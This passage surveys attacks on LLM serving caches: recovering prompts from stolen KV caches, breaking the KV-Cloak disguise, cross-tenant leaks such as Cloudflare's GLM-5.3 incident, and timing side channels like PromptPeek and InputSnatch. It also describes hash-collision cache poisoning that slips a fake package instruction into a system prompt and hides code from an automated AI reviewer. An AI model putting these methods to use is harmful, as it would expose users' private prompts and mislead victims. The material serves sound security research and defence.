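OpenAI notes that its cache contains keys and values, not the original prompt text. This gives little protection against an attacker who can also run the model. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker, such as a cloud operator, who has the model's weights and a copy of the stored cache. It tests three attacks on seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 real conversations.

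The simplest attack tries to reverse a calculation in the model's first layer, which multiplies each token's input vector by fixed matrices to get the token's key and value. An attacker who knows one of these matrices can try to undo the multiplication. This recovered prompts almost perfectly from LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B. It failed on most of the newer models because their keys and values are shorter than the input vector and don't contain enough information to determine it uniquely.

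The collision attack works forwards instead:

1. The attacker guesses the next token and runs their own copy of the model on it, after the tokens recovered so far.
2. They compare the resulting keys or values with the stored ones.
3. If the guess is far closer than other candidates, they accept it and move on to the next token.

An attacker who can check guesses one token at a time needs at most *n* × *V* guesses for a prompt of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, compared with *Vⁿ* for guessing the whole prompt at once. The attacker can save more time by trying likely tokens first. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, searching only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary took 2.17 seconds per layer on average and kept 96% of the accuracy.

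Luo and colleagues scored the results by similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. When the attacker had the exact weights and tuned the method on known prompts, the scores were 1.00 for all four LLaMA models and at least 0.98 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The cache from any one of the tested layers was enough. Against a fine-tuned model, an attacker with only the original weights scored 0.89 on the first layer, 0.26 on a middle layer and 0.76 on the last. With the weights of a different model, the score fell below 0.1. Keeping weights secret therefore helps against outsiders who steal a cache, but not against the provider or when the model is open.

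The third attack loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content." It was less accurate, with an average score of 0.58, but it may be the most relevant to other tenants. An ordinary customer can't read a provider's storage, but if a bookkeeping error put tenant A's blocks into tenant B's block table, the server itself would load A's cache, and B could ask the model to repeat the contents.

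A prompt's length seems to offer only limited protection. In the collision attack, one wrong token can spoil later guesses because the attacker continues from the wrong text. For a sample text on the fine-tuned model, the improved attack got 97.8% of tokens right. At that accuracy, the chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right is about 11% if errors are independent. An attacker who uses first-layer values avoids this problem in many models because each value depends only on its own token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives a method mathematically guaranteed to recover the exact prompt from a model's hidden states, the vectors from which it computes keys and values, in time that grows linearly with the prompt's length.

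Cached text can also reveal what came before it. Some systems try to reuse a long document's cache even when the document follows different text, which ordinary prefix caching does not allow. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a test system for this kind of reuse, put a family name before a passage and then kept only the passage's cache. When the model used that cache to answer questions, it revealed the name in 35 of 100 cases, but never when the original prompt had contained no name. A provider that shares a public document's cache in this way could therefore expose a private sentence that one customer had placed before the document.

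### Encrypting or disguising stored caches

Ordinary encryption makes a stolen cache unreadable, but it takes time. Luo and colleagues measured about 3.0 seconds per gigabyte to encrypt the cache of Llama-3.1-8B with AES, a standard cipher, compared with 3.4 seconds per gigabyte to compute it. At that rate, encrypting a prompt that fills the model's window would take about 52 seconds. A production system would probably need much less time, since the test used unoptimised code and many processors have built-in encryption instructions that handle over a gigabyte per second on one core. Google already encrypts the caches it writes to durable storage, so the delay evidently doesn't rule encryption out.

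Adding random noise was worse. Enough noise to block some of the attacks cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 67% to 28%. The collision attack still worked on LLaMA-3.2-1B.

Luo and colleagues proposed a faster method, KV-Cloak, which disguises the cache instead of encrypting it. It took 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, or about a quarter of a second for a full window. For one attention head, let *V* be a matrix with one row for each token in a block. KV-Cloak stores

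*C* = *S* · *P* · (*V* · *M* + *A*)

*M* scrambles each token's vector, *A* adds a marker to one row that the engine later uses for decoding, *P* shuffles the rows, and *S* mixes the rows together. The engine picks a new shuffle for every block but reuses the same *S*, *M* and *A*. A block of 16 tokens can be shuffled in about 21 trillion ways, and the security argument relied on that number.

Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke the scheme with a prompt that repeats a single token. All rows of *V* are then identical in the first layer, so shuffling them changes only the position of the marker. The 21 trillion shuffles produce just 16 different results. If *s*ᵢ is column *i* of *S* and *a* is the marker, subtracting one result from another cancels everything else:

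*C*ᵢ − *C*ⱼ = (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) · *a*ᵀ

The attacker can work out *a* and the columns of *S* from these differences. Since they know which token they sent, they can then recover *M*. A probe of 2,048 tokens was long enough in all 100 trials.

With the secrets recovered, Yi and colleagues identified every token in every complete block of 3,000 real prompts, on eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The shuffle still hid the order of tokens within each block. A language model's best guess at the order was exactly right for only 1 of 602 prompts, though the reconstructed texts were close to the originals in meaning. An attacker looking for a specific detail often doesn't need the order. Given the surrounding text and 100 candidates for a password, card number or similar detail, the attack picked the right one 97.5% of the time.

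The attacker must be able to read the disguised blocks and send prompts under the same secrets as the victim. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often real services meet these conditions. When they changed the secrets, the old calibration recovered only 0.4% of tokens, so separate secrets for each tenant would probably stop one tenant's probe from exposing another's data. The target prompts had at most 767 tokens, so applying the results to longer prompts is an extrapolation, though a plausible one because the attack treats each block separately.

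Their own proposal, VeilKV, returns to standard encryption and adds a check that nobody has altered the data. For prompts of 32 to 767 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, protecting the cache took between 103 and 555 milliseconds, and restoring it took between 37 and 494. KV-Cloak took about 32 and 51 milliseconds, respectively, in the same test. Part of the difference arises because VeilKV has to move data between the GPU and the CPU.

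Two other designs avoid decrypting the cache each time it returns to the GPU. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) moves overflow into protected host memory that the serving engine can't read and records which user owns each block. *Cachemir* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. *Cachemir* is 11 to 133 times faster than an earlier encrypted system that had no KV cache, but Luo and colleagues consider homomorphic encryption too slow for busy services.

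Isolation between tenants also depends on how the system assigns encryption keys. If all tenants share one key, encryption protects the data on a stolen drive, but an engine that fetches the wrong block will decrypt it and give it to the wrong customer. Google doesn't let customers supply their own keys for its durable cache. VeilKV ties each private part of a cache to its owner, request and key version, and checks all three before the model can use the data. In tests with altered labels, modified data and shortened files, it rejected all 493,640 invalid inputs.

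## Requests that receive another tenant's data

Isolation fails most directly when one tenant's data ends up in another tenant's request. The recipient gets the content itself, without having to measure response times or guess. In several known cases, a server reused memory that still held someone's old data. In others, it mistook one cached text for another.

### LeftoverLocals

*LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an early attack of this kind on a language model. The company found that on some GPUs, a program could read what another user's program had left in local memory, a small, fast area used as scratch space. The attacker has to run code on the same GPU as the victim but needs no special privileges, and the code that reads the memory can be shorter than ten lines.

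The company demonstrated the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT while the victim chatted with a 7-billion-parameter model. The attacker could read about 5.5 MB per GPU operation, or 181 MB over a whole query. About 80 MB of this was model weights, enough to recognise which open model the victim was using. The attacker then watched for the input to the model's last layer, a vector of about 4 KB, which is small enough to fit whole in local memory. Multiplying it by the last layer's weights, which anyone can download for an open model, gives the victim's next token.

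The stolen text had some missing, repeated and wrong words but was easy to follow. Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on a modified version of the victim program, in which it had replaced one routine with one more typical of optimised software.

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven GPU makers and found the flaw on those from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. By the January 2024 disclosure, Imagination had released a fix, Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips but not the M2 MacBook Air that Trail of Bits tested. AMD was still looking into possible fixes. NVIDIA and Arm said that their GPUs were not affected. Academic researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs years earlier, which may be why the company had already dealt with the problem.

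Users could also protect themselves by making every GPU program overwrite its local memory with zeros before it ends. But a compiler may remove the instructions that write the zeros, because the program never reads them.

An API customer can't run programs on the provider's GPUs, so LeftoverLocals mainly threatens people who share a GPU more directly. In 2026, however, customers of a hosted model received other people's data after just sending a long prompt.

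### The Workers AI leak

Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, Cloudflare's hosting service, Workers AI, sent 155 responses that contained data from other customers' requests. All of them came from GLM-5.3, a model made by Z.ai. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang.

Cloudflare offered the model with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache pool on its prefill servers had room for only 681,280. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), the company knew this before launch. Cloudflare assumed that SGLang would reject longer prompts with an error, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026).

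With windows this long, the pool can easily be too small, as vLLM's developers found with GLM-5.3 on H200 GPUs. The SGLang recipes in NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3/5.2* avoid the problem by limiting the window to 250,000 tokens on the H200 and 500,000 on the newer B200.

Prefill servers may have even less free memory than decode servers. For the earlier GLM-5.2, Cloudflare used 8-bit weights for prefill and 4-bit weights for decode, because each was faster in that role. The 8-bit weights took up about 88 GB of each GPU's memory, and the 4-bit weights about 52 GB. If Cloudflare set up GLM-5.3 the same way, that would explain why the prefill pool fell short.

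Suppose tenant B sent a prompt of 800,000 tokens, and each page of the cache held 64 tokens. The request would have gone through these steps:

1. The decode server reserves 12,500 pages for B's prompt. It doesn't erase them, because it expects the prefill server to fill them.
2. The prefill server finds that the prompt doesn't fit into its pool. SGLang marks the request as rejected and replaces the prompt with a placeholder of one token.
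3. A later check looks at whether the request has finished, but not at whether SGLang has rejected it. The request therefore continues.
4. The prefill server processes the placeholder and writes a single page.
5. The decode server reads all 12,500 reserved pages. The other 12,499 still contain whatever earlier requests left there, including tenant A's keys and values.
6. The model writes a fluent answer based on this data, and B receives it with the status code 200, which means success.

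The model never received B's own text, so B got no answer to its request. The failure also breached A's privacy. The cause resembles the bug that Cheong and colleagues reproduced, in which an engine counted a block as loaded when it was not, but here the error affected nearly the whole prompt at once.

Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, seven weeks before Cloudflare launched the model, but described it as nonsense output rather than a data leak. Both descriptions can be accurate because the output depends on what the pages held before. The pages may hold fragments of test data or nothing meaningful on a test server, but on a busy public service they are full of other customers' recent conversations.

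Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone exploited the bug on purpose, and the affected requests looked like ordinary work with long documents. But it would have been easy to exploit. At Cloudflare's list price of $1.40 per million input tokens, a prompt just over the limit costs about 95 cents. An attacker could not have chosen a victim, but could have repeated the request and collected any data it returned.

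Cloudflare's pre-launch tests checked status codes and answer streaming, and the faulty responses looked normal in both. A status test could have caught the bug only by sending a prompt longer than 681,280 tokens and treating a successful response as a failure. A content test would have been more general. For example, a tester could have hidden an unusual sentence in a very long prompt and asked the model to repeat it. The model would have failed because it never received the sentence.

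Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the leak late on 8 September. The next day, Cloudflare reproduced it within 25 minutes of declaring an incident and took the model offline for customers at 14:00 UTC. It restored access at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine, and published the details on 26 October.

### Late writes after a cancelled request

On the same day, the SGLang team described a wider group of faults that it calls "distributed use-after-free". A use-after-free error occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already freed. In disaggregated serving, the program and the memory can be on different machines.

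Suppose tenant A sends a long prompt and closes the connection while the prefill server is still sending the prompt's cache to the decode server. The decode server frees A's pages and gives some of them to tenant B. The prefill server keeps writing to the addresses it received earlier, so A's keys and values can overwrite B's. The data goes directly into the decode server's memory, so the software there has no chance to refuse it. B's answer may contain something from A's prompt or may be wrong.

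Unlike the Workers AI bug, which required a prompt larger than the pool, a late write requires only a cancelled request and unlucky timing. Cornelißen reports that SGLang's default settings had allowed late writes since the 0.4 series of early 2025. The fault affects installations that run prefill and decode on separate servers and move the cache with the fast-transfer programs Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. A single server that doesn't use these programs is not affected. Cornelißen mentions no known leak from this cause, but a customer who received a slightly strange answer would have had little reason to suspect one.

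Longer prompts give a late write more time to happen. Llama-3.1-8B's cache takes up 128 KiB per token, so over a 400-gigabit-per-second network link, sending the cache takes less than a millisecond for a 300-token prompt and about half a second for a 200,000-token prompt. In practice the transfer can last longer, because a server may send the cache in pieces while prefill is running. People are probably also more likely to cancel a request that keeps them waiting.

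To prevent late writes, the decode server must not reuse a cancelled request's pages until it knows that the prefill server has stopped writing. SGLang 0.5.21 protects Mooncake and NIXL installations by default, and version 0.5.22, released on 19 October, also protects MORI installations. Some of the fixes arrive only in 0.5.23, and the developers are not backporting any to older version series.

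A similar timing error can occur inside a single server. SGLang's equivalent of the block table has one row for each active request. When a prompt was too long to process in one step, SGLang released its row between steps and then assigned it a new one. cctry (2026), in *[Fix] data race in req_to_token pool*, explained that when the table was full, the scheduler could give the old row to another request and write that request's entries into it while the GPU was still reading the row for the long prompt. The GPU could then look up the wrong request's data. SGLang's developers merged a fix in February 2026.

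### Wrong matches in the cache

Even if every page has the right owner, a request can reuse the wrong cached text if two different texts produce the same cache key. Such a collision is very unlikely to happen by accident. With random keys of 64 bits, the chance that any two of *n* different blocks share a key is roughly

*n*² / 2⁶⁵

For a million blocks, or 16 million tokens, this comes to about one in 37 million. The greater danger is an attacker who searches for a matching key.

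*Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports such attacks on vLLM 0.6.4, an older version that used Python's built-in hash function for its keys. Unlike a secure hash function, this one can be run backwards, which allows a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker writes the harmful text and adds a few filler words. They then compute forwards from the start of the block with many choices for the first filler words, and backwards from the desired key with many choices for the last ones, until two results match. For a 64-bit key, this takes on the order of 2³² attempts in each direction, compared with 2⁶⁴ for blind guessing. Wu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on two processor cores. The matches worked every time, and each attack cost much less than a dollar.

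The example attack targets a system prompt, the standing instructions that an application places before each user's text. One block of this prompt gives the current date. The attacker sends the same prompt but replaces that block with a different one that has the same key. The replacement block tells the model that the software package "requests" is now called "request_beta", and ends with the filler "Convention tomato CourtScript".

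When the next user sends the real system prompt, vLLM finds the attacker's block and loads it instead of the correct one. Each block's key depends on the key before it, so all the later blocks also match the attacker's versions, which the model computed with the false instruction in its context. A user who asks for help with a program may then receive advice to install the attacker's package.

The attacker has to get the false block into the cache before the real one, which is difficult because a popular system prompt is almost always cached already. Wu and colleagues point out that several chat platforms, including Grok and Kimi, put the date in their system prompts, so the text changes once a day. An attacker could send a false version of the next day's prompt a few minutes before midnight, and every user who shares the cache could then receive it for up to 24 hours. They ran their experiments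 on their own server, not on these platforms. The attack fails if the attacker and the victims have separate caches, as customers of commercial services commonly do.

Another version of the attack hides text from the model. The attacker builds a harmful block whose key equals that of a harmless block earlier in the same prompt. vLLM loads the harmless block again in place of the harmful one, which the model never processes. A model that checks code for security problems could therefore approve a file without processing the dangerous part.

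Images can be even easier to confuse, since finding a collision may require no search. The tested version of vLLM computed an image's key from its raw pixel data and left out the dimensions and the colour palette. Two images that look completely different can therefore have the same key if their pixel data contains the same sequence of bytes, for example when one is wide and the other tall. Wu and colleagues used such a pair to get an image past an automated reviewer, which reused its stored result for the harmless image in the pair.

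A related flaw was reported in SGLang in 2026. According to VulDB's *Submit #831438*, a report to a public vulnerability database, SGLang's key for images and similar inputs left out the data's shape, its type and the tenant it belonged to. The submitter classified the flaw as cache poisoning. The official entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-10775 Detail*, lists only denial of service as the effect and describes an attack as local and difficult. The official rating seems a fair guide to how easily an outsider could use the flaw, but a poorer guide to the consequences on a server that shares stored image data between customers. On such a server, a false match would give one customer the results of another's file.

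Some applications use a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. An attacker can exploit this without a matching key by asking a question that is close in meaning to a common one but leads the model to give a harmful answer. The cache then returns that answer to other users. With a realistic similarity threshold of 0.8, this attack succeeded in 75% of attempts against GPTCache, a popular semantic cache. Systems that look up documents before answering can be more vulnerable because they add the same long documents to different questions, which makes the combined texts more alike.

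When keys are computed from exact text, a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, now vLLM's default, makes deliberate collisions impractical, provided that the input includes everything that affects the result, such as an image's dimensions. A random starting value also helps because it prevents the attacker from calculating keys in advance. Wu and colleagues report that vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix, a serving system from ByteDance, have adopted their proposals. They list SGLang's text cache as unaffected, probably because its radix tree compares the tokens themselves. Semantic caches have no equally reliable solution because they are designed to return an answer to a different question, so better similarity models and filters can only make bad matches rarer.

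### What each remedy would have stopped

A defence against one of these failures often does nothing about the others. The table shows the likely effect of the main remedies, inferred from how each one works.

| Remedy | Workers AI leak | Late write after a cancelled request | Deliberate key collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject long prompts before any transfer | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
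| Make the pool at least as large as the window | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Erase pages before reuse | Protects A's data, but B still gets a wrong answer | No effect, because the data arrives after the erasure | No effect |
| Compare checksums after a transfer | Detects it only if the checksum covers every page the decode server will read | Detects it if the data arrives before the check | No effect |
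| Check page tags before reading | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | No effect |
| Use cryptographic cache keys | No effect | No effect | Prevents it |

Cloudflare patched SGLang to reject over-long prompts before any data moves and enlarged the prefill pool to about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window. The larger pool removes the condition that triggered the bug, and early rejection still works if the pool later shrinks. The pool can shrink unintentionally because it gets whatever memory the weights leave free. Cornelißen therefore recommends comparing the pool with the window again after every change to the weights, their precision or how the model is split across GPUs. SGLang prints the pool's size when it starts, and Digital Matters reports that Cloudflare now compares the two sizes before each deployment.

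Erasing memory would have protected customers even though nobody knew about the bug. Engines normally skip this step to save time, but the writing itself seems fast. An H100 can write about 3.35 TB per second, so erasing the 16 GiB cache of a full-length Llama-3.1-8B prompt would take around 5 milliseconds, while prefill for the same prompt takes seconds.

The timing is harder to get right. If the engine erased pages as soon as a request ended, prefix caching would have nothing left to reuse, so the engine has to wait until it gives the pages to a new request. It then has to finish erasing them before the new data arrives from the prefill server, or it may erase that data too. Erasing the new data would produce wrong answers but would not expose anyone's text.

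A checksum is a short number computed from a larger piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. SGLang can compare a checksum of the cache after each transfer, but the option is off by default because of the extra work, and it doesn't yet support every model architecture. According to llm-d, a project that coordinates model servers across a cluster, a vLLM decode server can process a prompt itself, but an SGLang decode server can't. After a mismatch, SGLang would therefore have to abandon the request or start again on a prefill server, either of which is better than continuing with damaged data.

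Cloudflare had announced its own safeguard, page tags, in August, a few weeks before the leak began. Each page of GPU memory has a tag that changes whenever the page gets a new owner. The server records which pages and tags a request should use and checks them before the model reads the cache. If a faulty table sends A's request to a page that now belongs to B, the tags don't match and the server stops the request. Page tags should catch errors like the overwritten row in SGLang's table.

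In the Workers AI leak, by contrast, the decode server had properly reserved all of the pages for B, so their tags would have been correct even though their contents were wrong. Late writes can also leave A's data in a correctly tagged page that B owns. To catch either failure, the server would also need to record whether the expected data had arrived and whether anything had changed it since.

In Cloudflare's measurements, page tags reduced throughput by between 0.38% and 0.79%, and increased the response time of the slowest 5% of requests by at most 0.8%. The company tested prompts of 8,192 tokens with up to eight requests at once. A prompt that fills GLM-5.3's window has 128 times as many tokens and therefore many more pages to check, so the slowdown could be larger. Cloudflare turns the tags on separately for each deployment and hopes to reduce their overhead enough to use them everywhere.

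SGLang now rejects some settings it can't apply. Earlier versions changed or ignored some of these and continued with a warning. In *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), published on 4 December, LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, says that the cases it has addressed now stop the server at startup or produce an error for the request. For example, speculative decoding drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them. With two of the available methods, SGLang used to reduce the number of drafting steps to 1 whatever the operator had chosen, but now it fails to start instead. It also fails to start with options that the developers have removed. The developers will treat any remaining silent change to an explicit setting as a bug. *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a Korean guide to the release, adds that administrative functions now require their own key.

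The new rule addresses the behavior behind the Workers AI leak, in which the engine replaced something it couldn't handle and continued. However, the rule may not cover the same mismatch between context window and pool size, because operators set the window explicitly, while the pool size usually depends on how much memory is free. Operators who offer very long windows should still compare the two themselves.

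## What response times reveal about cached prompts

When the opening of a prompt is already in the cache, the server skips that part of prefill, so the first token of the answer comes sooner. If two tenants share a cache, either one can time its own requests to find out whether the other has recently sent a particular text, even if the software has no faults.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated how much time a hit saves. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. On an NVIDIA A100, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, a model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs

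2 × 7 billion / 312 trillion per second ≈ 0.045 milliseconds per token

Processing a token takes about 0.45 milliseconds on a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits, while reading its stored keys and values takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. A cache match of 256 tokens would therefore save about 115 milliseconds on this model and 12 milliseconds on a smaller model. A match of 4,096 tokens would save about 1.8 seconds on the larger model and 0.18 seconds on the smaller one. These estimates leave out attention and assume that the GPU runs at full speed, so real savings are often larger.

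### From yes-or-no answers to whole texts

With a single probe, the attacker learns only whether one candidate text is in the cache. But the engine also reuses partial matches, so the attacker can check a guess piece by piece, as in the collision attack on a stolen cache.

Suppose a medical application puts each patient's sex, age and diagnosis into a fixed prompt template, with 2, 100 and 500 possible entries respectively. An attacker who had to guess all three at once might need 100,000 attempts. If a fast response confirms each field separately, the attacker can find the sex first, then the age, then the diagnosis, in at most 2 + 100 + 500 = 602 attempts.

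The attacker needs to know the form, because any unknown text before the secret would prevent a match. The form also limits the possible answers. vLLM reuses only full blocks, so the attacker must also know the fixed text that follows a short field. If all three fields fall in the same block, the attacker again has 100,000 combinations to try.

An attacker without a template can use a language model to suggest likely next tokens, as in PromptPeek, the attack that Wu and colleagues presented alongside the Windows and Linux example. With some knowledge of the prompt, PromptPeek recovered over 90% of tokens with fewer than ten guesses each. The rest can take far more. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Names and other specific details are often the tokens worth stealing, and they are often the hardest to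 guess.

A known template helps an attacker most when the secret is short. One test prompt asked for a diet and exercise plan and had blanks for sex, age, weight and height. PromptPeek recovered all four values in 60 guesses.

### Reading the order of answers

PromptPeek doesn't measure small differences in time. It relies on a scheduling policy in SGLang called longest prefix match, which serves waiting requests in order of how many of their tokens are already in the cache. To guess the next token of a prompt, the attacker proceeds as follows:

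1. They send a group of identical dummy requests that end in a very unlikely token. These keep the server busy, so that later requests have to queue.
2. They send several guesses, followed by a second group of the same dummies.
3. The server sorts the queue. A correct guess matches as many tokens as the dummies, whose text is now also in the cache, and keeps its place ahead of the second group. Wrong guesses match one token fewer and move to the back.
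4. If one guess returns before the second group of dummies and the others return after it, that guess is correct.

PromptPeek at least partly recovered an average of 99% of prompts across three sets when the attacker knew the template, and 95% when the attacker had no background knowledge. Without background knowledge, it fully recovered 56 of 180 prompts from an online marketplace, recovered parts of 102, and recovered nothing from 22. It did better on 1,000 short instructions, fully recovering 899.

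The published request counts also leave out the dummies. Each group must be larger than the server's largest batch, which was 16 in these tests, so every round needs at least 34 dummies. Wu and colleagues sent one guess per round when they counted requests. A real attacker would send more guesses at once, which requires fewer dummies per guess but wastes some guesses.

*OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same signal but improves the attacker's guesses. It assumes that the attacker knows the general subject of the victim's prompts, such as medicine or finance, but not the template. The attacker first trains a small model on public text about that subject, then trains it further on tokens it predicts poorly. For example, the model ranked "skin" 478th as the next token after "Patient presents", so the second stage trains it to prefer "skin" to its original first choice. The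 paper calls this stage reinforcement learning, although the training examples are a fixed set of pairs.

On questions about company finances, training cut the average from 241 requests per token to 19, the largest improvement in the study. The ordinary first stage of training alone brought it down to 21. On two sets of medical questions, the average fell from 42 to 22 and from 629 to 209. Training on the wrong subject made the attack less efficient. A model trained on finance needed 967 requests per token for the second medical set, about 50% more than with no training.

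Both attacks work only if the server handles requests with the longest cached matches first. This was SGLang's default when Wu and colleagues tested it, but Sun and Xiao report that it no longer is, so an operator would have to choose it. Even without this setting, better guesses would help an attacker who measures response times.

### Reading the time to first token

The Early Bird attack measures time directly, so it works with any scheduling order. Song and colleagues tried to recover the hidden instructions of a chatbot running on SGLang over a local network. To test a guess, they compared its time to first token with that of a prompt ending in a rare token. One comparison detected 88% of one-token hits, with 10% false positives. Ten comparisons raised detection to 99% and cut false positives to 0.3%.

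Repeating a measurement is hard because each probe puts its own text in the cache, so a second identical probe would be fast whether or not the victim had sent the text. Song and colleagues cleared the cache with unrelated requests, which took about five seconds. They could then reload the chatbot's instructions by sending it an ordinary message. But an attacker looking for another user's private message usually can't make that user send it again.

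The attack averaged 5.6 guesses and 111 requests per recovered token, excluding positions where it gave up after 80 guesses. It recovered an average of fewer than 12 tokens from the 100 sets of instructions it did best on, out of 200. The longest recovered text had 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests. Song and colleagues attribute the limited recovery to their guessing model rather than to the timing, and OptiLeak's results make that explanation plausible.

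*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a medical form with six known fields, served by vLLM. It models prefill time as proportional to (*n* − *k*) × *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *k* is the number already cached. The attacker takes sample measurements in advance, then estimates from each response time how many blocks matched. For prompts of 1,600 tokens, the estimate was exactly right up to 87% of the time, and the attack identified matching fields almost perfectly.

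Zheng and colleagues also tested the attack under realistic limits of five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and 250,000 tokens of cache space. The best method for finding the patient's disease succeeded in 62% of 200 cases, and the best method for recovering the complete form succeeded in 12.5%. Without these limits, the attack recovered the complete form in 49% of cases, but took an average of about 500,000 attempts and almost 22 hours. The attacker could not tell whose form it was unless the text named the patient.

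Semantic caches, which return a stored answer to a similar question, give a much stronger signal because a hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds. Song and colleagues used one to test whether someone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. Using five differently worded probes, they detected 95% of such requests but also wrongly flagged 15% of requests that named the same person with a different illness. A positive result is therefore better evidence of which person was named than of which illness.

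### Text before a shared document

All of these prompt-cache attacks fail if the attacker doesn't know how the victim's prompt begins. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SpliceLeak, an attack meant to work without that knowledge on systems that can reuse a document's cache even when the text before it differs. SpliceLeak targets the private text just before a document the attacker knows.

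vLLM with LMCache loads the document's cache in chunks of 256 tokens and recomputes the parts that no longer fit. Each full chunk added about 39 milliseconds to the response time, and each leftover token added about 0.13 milliseconds. SpliceLeak uses this pattern to estimate the length of the private text to within about 30 tokens. The attacker then sends filler of the right length, a guess at the last private token, and the document. According to Sun and colleagues, a correct guess leaves the engine less to recompute, so the answer comes sooner. After finding the last token, the attacker works backwards through the private text.

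SpliceLeak recovered all ten target tokens in each of 65 tests, using 63 requests per token to try each of 21 candidates three times. The tests gave the attacker a candidate list that always included the right token, so they show that response times can identify a correct guess, but not that an attacker would come up with it. Sun and colleagues expect unstructured private messages to need 100 or more candidates per token. The attack also requires the exact length of the private text, so an attacker with an estimate that is off by up to 30 tokens would probably have to try dozens of alignments.

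In a separate test with a known medical template, the attack picked the right entry from a short list in all 30 cases on each of two models. Sun and colleagues attribute the long delay after a wrong guess to a failed prefix match, so this success may reflect the ordinary leak more than the new one.

| Attack | Signal | Test system | What the attacker knows | Requests used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek | Order of answers | SGLang, Llama2-13B, one A100 | Template, user's input or neither | 18 to 212 guesses per token, plus dummies |
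| Early Bird | Time to first token | SGLang, Llama-3.1-70B in 4-bit form, A100s | Similar system prompts | 111 per recovered token |
| InputSnatch | Time to first token | vLLM, LLaMA-2 70B, eight A40s | Complete form | About 1,100 to 2,200 per victim, within limits |
| OptiLeak | Order of answers | SGLang, Qwen2.5-3B | Subject area | 19 to 305 per token after training |
| SpliceLeak | Time to first token | vLLM with LMCache, two 7B models, A40s | The shared document and a candidate list | 63 per token |

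### What makes the signal stronger or weaker

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou et al., 2026) measured response times for cache hits and misses on models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between hits and misses was negligible on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. It grew with model size and the length of the match, since both increase the work that a hit saves. A faster GPU narrows the gap because it completes the extra work of a miss sooner. For Llama2-7B, the gap was much smaller on an H100 than on an A100.

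To compare these conditions, Pennas and colleagues calculated how much the response times of hits and misses overlap. If *p* and *q* are the probability densities of the two sets of times, then

overlap = ∫ min( *p*(*t*), *q*(*t*) ) d*t* = 1 − TV(*P*, *Q*)

TV is the total variation distance used earlier to define isolation. An overlap of 0.4 would therefore limit the attacker's advantage from one response time to 0.6.

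Load hides the difference in response time between cache hits and misses because queueing adds delays unrelated to the cache. As Pennas and colleagues sent more requests per second to a 13-billion-parameter model, the difference for matches of up to 500 tokens shrank until hits and misses looked alike. They found the same at high request rates for every model they tested, and concluded that load removes the leak.

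A busy server does not seem to hide cache hits on long prompts. Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic on an L40S GPU at a quarter and half of its capacity. For a secret of 1,024 tokens, the first-token time of the attacker's probe gave an advantage of at most 0.19 in telling a hit from a miss. A hit typically saved 1 to 16 milliseconds, while the standard deviation of response times was 43 to 91 milliseconds. For a secret of 4,096 tokens, the advantage was 0.79 to 0.97. Load hides a hit only when queueing delays are large compared with the time saved, and an attacker can wait for a quiet period. Sun and Xiao also detected hits on shorter secrets under load by timing other requests in the queue.

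Larger cache blocks make prompts harder to guess but make each correct guess easier to detect. SGLang can match single tokens, so PromptPeek and Early Bird could test one token at a time. When Song and colleagues allowed reuse only in units of at least four tokens, the recovery rate fell from 91.5% to 49%, and the average number of requests per token rose from 215 to 471. With the 256-token blocks that vLLM uses for DeepSeek V4, an attacker would already have to know almost all of a block to guess the rest.

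An attack ends if the cache evicts the victim's blocks before the attacker has finished, and the attacker's own guesses speed up eviction. In PromptPeek's tests, the length of the recovered text stayed about the same with up to 200 simulated users (0.8 requests per second in total) and fell sharply above that. Sun and Xiao found that, at three quarters of capacity, the victim's text had been evicted in 2% to 11% of trials when the cache was about half full and in 26% to 32% when it was 94% full.

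Finally, the probe has to reach a server that holds the victim's cache. If a service spreads requests evenly over *N* servers with separate caches, one probe reaches the right server with probability 1/*N*, and *i* probes do so at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*i*

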